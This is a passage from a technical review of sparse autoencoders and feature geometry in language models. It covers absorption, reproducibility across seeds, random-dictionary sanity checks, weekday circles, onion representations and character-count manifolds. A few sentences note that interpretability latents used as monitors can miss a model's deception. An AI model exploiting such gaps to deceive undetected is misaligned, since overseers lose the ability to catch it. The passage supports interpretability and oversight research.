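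In a toy version, Chanin and colleagues generated data from four perpendicular features. When the features were active independently of each other, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 could be active only if feature 0 was too, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 appeared, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both. So the method can find the right units if they mostly occur separately, but it has trouble when one always implies another, as being a greyhound implies being a dog. Many ordinary concepts are related in this way.

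Absorption occurred in every dictionary the team tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. No latent in the public dictionaries identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. If a latent for deception doesn't activate, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or a more specific latent may have absorbed that kind of deception.

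### The same data with a different seed

A sparse autoencoder's training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. If sparse autoencoders uncovered a network's own list of features, two runs on the same data with different seeds should produce roughly the same dictionary, apart from the order of the entries.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents across the two runs to maximize similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and only 30% did in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents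 appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good labels, so a readable label does not show that another run would find the same latent.

A much larger experiment found more order than we would expect if the unmatched latents were noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of latents turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. Switching off the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

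The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run represents this region with a different set of axes. To test whether that could cause the instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features placed in a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always recovered the other 80. The latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well. In a real model, a plane like this might hold one two-dimensional object, such as a circle of weekdays, and no list of separate directions would be the right description of it.

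The share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% with more training, even after 10 billion tokens. The older autoencoders with a sum penalty were much more consistent, with 0.3% unstable latents in one comparison. But they explained 83% of the variation in the activations, while a similarly sparse TopK version explained 89%.

Even if every training run produced the same features, they might not be the ones the network uses. In the example of cubes and eggs, every seed should lead to a dictionary of the same four objects, because that dictionary has the lowest loss. It would still be the wrong dictionary for a network that computes with colour and shape.

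### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers can also test sparse autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings, the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on these random networks had interpretability scores close to those for the trained models. In a control that gave every token fresh random noise as its embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

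The likely reason is that text has a sparse structure before any network processes it. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network can pass on enough information about the word for a latent to detect it. A latent for a single word is also very easy to label. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens each latent responded to. This variety increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Dictionaries for trained models therefore do seem to contain more abstract latents, but the usual scores don't show it. Reproducibility is more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran their test on a random GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many labels still scored well.

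In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first checked whether autoencoders could recover features from artificial data, made by adding up vectors from a list of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 vectors were active at a time, and some vectors were active much more often than others. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true vectors, almost all among the most frequent, and the TopK design recovered 43%.

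They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with parts of the dictionary fixed at random values. In the "frozen" version, the directions never changed from their random starting points. In the "soft-frozen" version, they could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started. The soft-frozen dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
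|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen result is a little less striking than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, and training can point this component anywhere in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the dictionary can still learn quite a lot. The fully frozen dictionary is a stricter test, and it did noticeably worse at explaining variation (0.58) and changing facts (0.57 to 0.62). But it was just as good at identifying concepts in one comparison, with a score of 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents, some will line up with a given concept by luck.

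These experiments cast more doubt on the scores than on the dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the approach. But good scores had been much of the evidence that dictionaries contain a network's real features, and random directions can score nearly as well.

### Putting the reconstruction back

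A more direct test is to replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. Researchers usually report the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers. On this scale, 100% means the model predicts as well as with its original activations, and 0% means it predicts no better than with those activations all set to zero.

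For the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, this share rose from 91.5% with 768 latents to 98.0% with 98,304. These figures make the reconstructions look better than they are, because the baseline sets a whole layer's activations to zero, which severely damages the model. If a model's loss were 3 normally and 13 with zeros, recovering 98% would leave the loss at 3.2, and the model would give the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (in the geometric mean). Making the dictionary 128 times larger removed only about three quarters of the shortfall. Some of what remains may be rare latents that a still larger dictionary would find, but some may not be a sum of sparse directions.

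The gap also complicates steering. If researchers edit the code and feed the new reconstruction to the model, any change in behaviour may come from the edit or from the reconstruction error. They can separate the two by adding only the change that the edit makes to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited code. An unedited code then leaves the model exactly as it was.

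Even with a perfect score here, we could not tell which units a network uses. The attribute and object dictionaries both rebuild every cube and egg exactly, so the model would recover 100% of its loss with either one.

### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, identifies two assumptions behind the hope for a complete list of features. The first is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent everything they compute with as directions. The success of dictionaries and probes supports only the weak form. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand without reference to the rest of the network. Together they make up the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a big enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe a model completely.

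The assumption about meaning is hard to apply even to simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds, or whether a network should also have a direction for "greyhound". Some variables may have no meaning outside the program that uses them. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Looking at the texts on which such a variable is active would probably reveal very little about it.

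Smith's other argument, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave according to a rule it doesn't represent. A chess program may well represent the board, but it must also determine which moves are legal. If it did this only by using represented rules, it would need another rule for applying each one. At some point it must simply act correctly without using a further rule, and it then knows how knights move only in the sense that it moves them correctly.

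A system's goals may not be represented anywhere inside it. Bacteria behave in ways that promote their own reproduction, though nothing inside a bacterium represents that goal. Similarly, if a chess engine chooses move A over move B after searching 200 moves ahead, it must store the decision somewhere, but the reason for the choice is the outcome of the whole search and may not exist as a variable anywhere. A complete catalogue of the engine's variables could therefore still omit why it plays as it does.

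The chess engine argument shows that a model can have a behaviour without representing it, though not that any particular trait of a language model works like this. Language models are not chess engines, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. Still, the possibility means that a catalogue of features can't guarantee that a model lacks a trait. Researchers would learn something important by finding a direction for deception and showing that it affects what the model does, but the model could still deceive people even if they searched the entire catalogue and found no such direction.

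Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident, and that the strong view had become much less common among researchers.

### Dictionaries as case analysis

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be useful even if the network itself contains no such list of features. The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that they sort a network's activations into cases, much as a software tester sorts inputs into classes.

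The object dictionary does this well for objects in its training data. To turn a red cube into a blue one, a researcher switches off "red cube" and switches on "blue cube", which adds (b + c) − (r + c) = b − r to the activation. The attribute dictionary makes the same change by replacing "red" with "blue". Which dictionary matches the network's own variables therefore doesn't matter for these edits, but it does for the blue egg, which the object dictionary cannot represent if the training data contained none.

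On this view, disagreement between dictionaries is not a problem, because there are many sensible ways to divide inputs into cases. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a list of what a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Where consistency is important, Gerasimov and colleagues show that one can build a new dictionary from the most reproducible latents of several runs, with little or no loss in reconstruction after brief further training.

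The defence is weakest on coverage. A tester's classes are useful because every input belongs to one of them and the labels are accurate. Absorption makes a latent's label inaccurate, so someone who checks how a model treats words starting with S by looking at the S latent will miss "short" without warning. Cases from a dictionary are therefore better for discovering what a model does than for ruling out other behaviour.

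Steering has similar limits. When Ronge and colleagues repeated Anthropic's main demonstrations with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, they could extract some latents and steer with them. But the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and latents for similar themes were hard to tell apart.

Much of this research is hard to compare because studies use "works" to mean different things. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and separated four claims that researchers often conflate: that a dictionary recovers a known structure, that its labels predict when its latents are active, that it identifies computations the model actually performs, and that it helps with a practical task. A dictionary that succeeds at one of these may still fail at the others.

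The difference between the last two is the easiest to overlook. The survey describes a counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines two components. One tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while the other can affect the output but is normally dormant. When a researcher copies a value along the combined direction, the signal from the first component activates the second. The model's answer changes as expected, but through a route the model did not use before the edit.

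Which cases are worth separating also depends on the task. A search engine that works across languages may do better if a researcher removes the latents that indicate a text's language, but someone who wants a chatbot to answer in Italian needs to strengthen that same information. On one benchmark of the second task with Llama 3.1, a simple method that adds the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same idea using latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does show that a dictionary is not automatically the best tool for a known target.

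Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who already know what they are looking for to start with a supervised probe, and those who want to control a model's output to try simple directions in activation space before turning to a sparse autoencoder. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when researchers don't know what to look for, or when the same latents can be used to study many questions.

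## Days of the week as a circle

Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. This is the best-known case in which a list of separate directions may be the wrong description. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the circle with sparse autoencoders and argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that it is a single two-dimensional feature.

### Finding circles among latents

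If a model stores the weekday as a point on a circle, an autoencoder could rebuild these points with two latents, but both would usually have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty favours a larger set of latents spread around the circle, with only a few active for any one day. Neighbouring latents have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues searched for circles by grouping latents with high cosine similarity.

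"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, it rebuilt the model's activations using only that cluster's latents, then plotted the result along its main axes of variation. Of roughly 500 clusters inspected by eye, three showed clear circles, one each for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, with the items in order around each circle. The circle's radius grew with intensity, the largest axis of variation, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

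The researchers also looked through about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, a larger open model, and found circles for weekdays and months, but nothing else as clear. Tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. The researchers couldn't tell whether such shapes are rare or their method misses most of them. Shi and colleagues still regarded the question as open in September 2026.

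### Changing Monday to Thursday

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Pairing each of seven days with each of seven durations gave 49 weekday questions, and a similar set for months had 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

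The intervention had two steps. First, the team numbered the days α = 0 to 6 and trained a linear probe on the activation at the day's name. The probe used only the five dimensions with the most variation, and its target was the point

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set its components outside the circle's plane to their average over all the prompts, so only the position on the circle could carry information to later layers about which day the question named. If the edit changes Monday to Thursday, the answer to "two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

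In the early layers of both models, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday question. At layer 8 of Mistral, the weekday edits left the new answer 2.58 logits ahead of the old one on average, which makes it about 13 times as probable. Edits using the plane from the autoencoder clusters gave a smaller lead of 2.01 logits, which makes the new answer about 7 times as probable. But that plane transferred better to other layers. At layer 6 it gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe trained on layer 8 left the two answers about equally probable.

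The team also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle. The angle largely determined Mistral's answer, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

### Where the addition happens

These edits show that the models read the day from the circle, but not how they add two days to it. Rotating the point by two sevenths of a turn would be an elegant way to do this, and Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model uses a less elegant method.

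They first swapped parts of the activation between prompts and found that the model combines its two inputs in the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A probe could find the weekday or month circle at the name of the day or month, but it couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already done the addition.

Feucht and colleagues found that the model computes an ordinary sum at layer 18. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. When they copied from "6+8=" into a month question, the model output February. Even when the model got a month question wrong, it had often computed the right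 sum and then failed to convert it.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, perform most of this computation for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. They represent the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 fall on the same point.

"Fundamental unit of computation" is too strong a description of the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B. The circle stores the day, but the addition uses other circles that represent numbers. Mistral may not work the same way, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. Their result also doesn't support the view that features are one-dimensional, because each number circle needs two dimensions.

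### Applying the definition by hand

Any two numbers can be plotted in a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it meets either of two conditions:

- It is *separable*, meaning that it splits into two statistically independent parts. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
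- It is a *mixture*, meaning that some of its points lie in fewer dimensions than the rest, such as on a line within the plane. A set of dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed would qualify.

A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible. To apply this to the weekdays, place them at the corners of a regular heptagon and assume that all seven are equally common:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
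|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 0.623 | −0.782 |

If the two coordinates were independent, every value of the first would occur with every value of the second, so the points would form a grid. A straight line meets a circle at no more than two points, so a grid that fits on a circle has at most four points. The seven days can't form a grid however we rotate the axes, so they are not separable. Four equally common seasons would be separable, because they form a square, which splits into two independent yes-or-no features just as the square of coloured eggs and cubes splits into colour and shape.

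A problem with the mixture condition is that, taken literally, it makes the days of the week a mixture and therefore reducible. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so they lie on a line that misses the other five days. Any finite set of points that spans a plane would also be reducible, since any two points lie on a line.

Engels and colleagues recognise that real data rarely fit the strict conditions exactly, and they use two scores in practice. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into one narrow band. The separability index is the information, in bits, that one coordinate still gives about the other under the best rotation. We can calculate both for the exact heptagon and compare them with the team's measurements:

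| Points | Mixture index (lower is less reducible) | Separability index (higher is less reducible) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial mixture | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Artificial separable feature | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Weekdays in GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Exact heptagon | 0.29 | 1.95 |
| Artificial irreducible feature | 0.18 | 2.68 |

The real weekdays fall in the middle. Nearly half of the points fit into one thin band, which counts against a clean circle. The weekday cluster still ranks 9th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores, with years 15th and months 28th. The scores therefore favour irreducibility only as a matter of degree. They are also purely statistical, as the team acknowledges, and do not measure what the model does with the feature.

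### One circle, two axes or seven directions

We can describe the weekday plane in three natural ways: as one circular feature whose value is an angle, as two linear features whose values are the coordinates in the table, or as seven directions, one for each day. All three descriptions reproduce the seven points exactly.

The two-axis description is the least attractive account of meaning. Any rotated pair of axes would work equally well, and a single coordinate doesn't identify a day, since 0.623 could be Tuesday or Sunday. The seven directions have clear labels, which are enough for someone who only wants to know which day a text mentions, but the labels don't explain why Tuesday is next to Wednesday.

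In a note on multidimensional features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues tried something similar at layer 30 of Mistral, plotting phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in the plane defined by the plain day names. The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next.

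This result favours the circle, though less decisively than it seems to. A defender of seven directions could describe late Tuesday as partly Tuesday and partly Wednesday. An equal mixture of the two has the same angle as the midpoint of the arc between them and is only 10% closer to the centre, which hardly matters if the angle encodes the day. But the circle predicts which days will blend, while a list of directions needs that information added separately.

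Olah's main point was that the dispute matters less for the linear representation hypothesis than it might appear to. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-wrote, had defined linearity by combining the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they follow the rules of addition and scaling. Olah keeps only the second claim.

A circle can be linear in this sense if each point on it lies on a ray from zero. Moving along Tuesday's ray changes how strongly the model represents Tuesday, and moving around the circle changes the day. The cone in GPT-2 fits this description well. Each ray is also an ordinary direction, so a probe or steering vector for Tuesday still works. We could regard the circle as an infinite family of one-dimensional features, but no small subset of them would be special.

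By this standard, the weekday circle is no counterexample to linearity. Engels and colleagues agree. They had originally called their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, and later added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. They propose to keep the usual sum of features but let each term be a small subspace:

h(x) ≈ V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + V₃f₃(x) + …

Here f₁ might be the two coordinates of the weekday, and V₁ the matrix that maps them into activation space. The subspaces for different features still have to be almost perpendicular.

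### Angles that carry meaning

The circle is a bigger problem for superposition as an explanation of why directions overlap. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the directions also formed a regular polygon, but it made no difference which features were next to each other. If we ignore rotations and reflections, seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders and twelve months in almost 20 million, but only one order of each matches the calendar.

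*SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) uses this to argue about what it means to understand an activation space. In its thought experiment, one researcher has to explain the space to another, who will then build a working copy. Using only the theory of superposition, the first researcher could describe every latent and say when it is active, then tell the second to choose any set of nearly perpendicular directions. The copy would have the right latents active on the right texts, but Tuesday might end up next to Saturday, and the rest of the model would lose whatever it gets from the order of the days. Sending the full table of directions would fix the copy but wouldn't explain the space, because the first researcher doesn't understand the table either.

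One could reply that the theory only needs to include correlations between features, and Prieto and colleagues provide good evidence for this. In their Wikipedia data, months that are close in the calendar tend to appear with similar words, and the raw word counts for the twelve months already form a circle. An autoencoder that compressed 10,000 words into 1,000 dimensions learned the circle too, with "Christmas" and "summer" aligned with their months. It was trained only to reconstruct lists of words, so the circle can form without any calculation of dates. This would explain why GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions.

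The circle therefore doesn't require an entirely new theory, but explaining it through correlations means accepting Mendel's point that the angles contain information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from a lack of space, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships such as Monday lying between Sunday and Tuesday.

Mendel thought it quite likely that the next theory would replace superposition instead of adding to it. Suppose a model placed sentences so that the distance between them matched their difference in meaning. A sentence about a blue boat would then be near sentences about other boats and sentences about other blue things. A sparse autoencoder might find latents for "boat" and "blue", but these would be clusters in a space organised by difference in meaning.

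### Onions

Olah thought it far more serious for a representation to break the rules of addition and scaling than to have several dimensions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that breaks these rules. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single activation forward, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

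The straightforward solution is to give each position its own subspace, but the smallest networks don't have room for it. They use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs and mark its position by size. With made-up scales, the sequence B, D, A would be stored as

h = 1·B + 0.1·D + 0.01·A

The largest component is B, so the network outputs B first. It then receives B as its next input and removes it from the activation, which leaves D as the largest component. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Scaling B down moves it to a later position rather than making it fainter, so the condition that scaling changes intensity fails.

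To test this, the team changed one token in the stored sequence by subtracting its vector and adding another, at the scale for that position. They compared these edits with swaps of linear subspaces, and counted an edit as successful only if the network then produced exactly the intended sequence:

| Size of activation | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | Onion edit |
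|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The top row is a clear but narrow counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent everything linearly. An onion is only useful for reading items back in a fixed order, and the team didn't look for onions in transformers. The bottom row shows that an edit can succeed even when it assumes the wrong kind of representation. The onion edit works 94% of the time on the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position.

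### When any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers can't use any map they like to find features, even if features can be nonlinear. The paper studies causal abstraction, a common standard for saying that a network implements an algorithm. Under this standard, a researcher looks for a reversible map from activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as implemented if replacing a variable's value with its value from another input changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts.

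Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task. The other assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

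If every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation, run the algorithm itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. In one task, a model had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after an introduction that mentions Juana and Kristi. With a nonlinear map, they matched a simple algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the edits succeeded 100% of the time. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task. They say they have no formal justification for taking this as support for linear representations, though it is a natural reading.

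A definition of a feature therefore has to limit how complicated the map from activations to values can be. Otherwise, every network would count as having every feature. Requiring a linear map is one limit, though it would exclude the onion. Testing the map on cases unlike those used to train it is another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear map failed when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another.

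The weekday circle does well by both standards. Engels and colleagues read it with a linear map from five dimensions to two, and a plane they found without using any day labels worked nearly as well. The number circles in Llama meet a harder version of the second standard. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes only on sums such as 8 + 5, then used them to change the model's answers about weekdays, months and hours. But they had to scale the edits up tenfold, so the probes may not capture everything the model uses to represent the sum.

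## Character counts on a curve, and what a dictionary does to it

A list of seven directions describes the weekdays almost as well as a circle does, because there are so few of them. The two kinds of description differ more clearly for a quantity with many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies one such quantity, the number of characters since the last line break, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The count ran from 1 to 150 in the paper's tests.

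To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and court rulings, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space. Its input is tokens, which don't come with character counts. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku put a high probability on breaks in the right places at every width.

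Much of their analysis follows a single prompt, in which the current line has 42 characters, the width is 50 and the likely next word is "aluminum". The word takes ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the line has to break.

### A curve in six dimensions

The team started with a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The activations of ten latents rose and fell smoothly with the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two were usually active at a time. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges.

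This overlap suggested a continuous curve. To look for it, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations at each count, which gave 150 points. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variation among them, and in those dimensions the points formed a twisting curve, a little like a helix. The curve is one-dimensional because moving along it changes only the count, but it needs the other dimensions to bend in.

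A linear probe alone would not have revealed the curve. After layer 1, such a probe explained 98.5% of the variation in the count, so someone could easily have concluded that Haiku stores the count along a single direction.

Two interventions showed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. When the researchers set it to zero at one early layer, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to some other value c:

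a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here, a is the original activation and μ_c is the average activation at count c. They made this edit at the last two tokens in three early layers. Editing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. Attention heads, the units that make up the attention step, compare the character count with the line width. A head multiplies the activations at two tokens by learned matrices and takes the dot product of the results. The larger the product, the more information the head moves from the earlier token to the later one.

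Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. The idea is easiest to see on a plain circle. If count i has angle ωi and width k has angle ωk, their dot product is

(cos ωi, sin ωi) · (cos ωk, sin ωk) = cos ω(k − i)

Rotating the count by a further angle ωε changes this to cos ω(k − i − ε), which is largest when ε characters remain. The result depends only on k − i, so the same rotation works for every line width.

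This wouldn't work if the model stored each quantity as a single number along a direction. The head could then only scale and shift the two numbers and multiply them together. For a count of 42, the product would be 2,100 at width 50 and 6,300 at width 150, so the signal would be stronger where the end of the line is further away.

One such head isn't precise enough. The first one the team examined gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two others in the same layer use different offsets, and their outputs change most in other ranges. Together, the three heads place each number of remaining characters at a different point on a curve in two dimensions.

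Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to averages scored 0.91 on real text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also used this mechanism to predict a failure they had not yet seen. Some of the heads that look back to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which originally had a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code.

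### Why the curve bends

A model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, but this would use 150 dimensions. It could instead put them all on one line, but then count 150 would be 150 times as far from zero as count 1. Transformers also rescale activations between layers, which removes much of the information in their length.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and more bends make it a better one. Suppose we spread the 150 counts around one circle, so that neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. Alternatively, we can place them on three circles at once, in six dimensions, going around the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. If all the points have length 1, the cosine similarity of two counts d apart is cos θ in the first case and (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ)/3 in the second, where θ is 2.4d degrees:

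| Difference between counts | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 30 | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With three circles, neighbouring counts are 2.2 times as far apart, and counts that differ by 20 are already almost perpendicular. But similarity no longer falls steadily as the difference between counts grows. It drops to −0.44, rises to about zero and drops again.

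Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern, which they call ringing, in Haiku's count representations. They also showed that it arises whenever many points are squeezed into few dimensions and only near neighbours are kept similar. The real curve only approximates three circles, because it has two ends and its latents widen. Still, the circles explain at most 10% less of the variation than the best axes in the same number of dimensions.

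The curve appears only when the outputs of several attention heads are added together. Each of the important heads in the first layer writes its output almost along a straight ray. Five of these heads together explain 93% of the variation in the character count, and eleven heads from the first two layers explain 97%.

### Ten latents or one curve

The ten latents and the curve describe the same thing. Rebuilding the activations from the latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the latents' directions.

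The latents don't show how the attention heads transform the curve as a whole. If ten latents described the character count and ten more described the line width, a head's comparison of the two would appear as up to 100 separate interactions between pairs of latents, with no indication that they all come from one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax".

The geometric description, however, does not help researchers find the curve. The team first tried to understand the task with only probes and interventions and made little progress. They had not realised that the model represents line width separately from character count, or that it represents the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the latents. For other steps, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they had no geometric description and relied on latents throughout.

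A curve of counts also omits some detail. Three latents were active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one responded at all line widths, another mainly on long lines, and the third mainly when the line was almost full.

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. They found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks, and that automatic labels can misdescribe the latents that track position.

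### Capture, shattering and dilution

Ten latents for a curve in six dimensions is fairly economical. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how often dictionaries do this well, and distinguished three ways to represent a manifold:

- In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds every point. The group has no more members than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, and its members are active together.
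- In *shattering*, each latent covers its own patch of the manifold, and moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on.
- In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point and their patches overlap. The whole group is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Formally, a dictionary captures a manifold to precision ε if there is a group S of at most k latents, where k is the dimension of the manifold's subspace, such that every point x on the manifold satisfies

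‖x − Σ_(i∈S) f_i(x) φ_i‖ ≤ ε

Bhalla and colleagues proved that good reconstruction guarantees this if the dictionary contains k directions that span the right subspace, an ideal encoder chooses the code, and any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For the six-dimensional count subspace, that limit is 1/11, which is very strict for a dictionary with far more directions than dimensions. Ordinary latents also can't be negative, so two of them can cover only the wedge between their directions, not a whole circle around zero.

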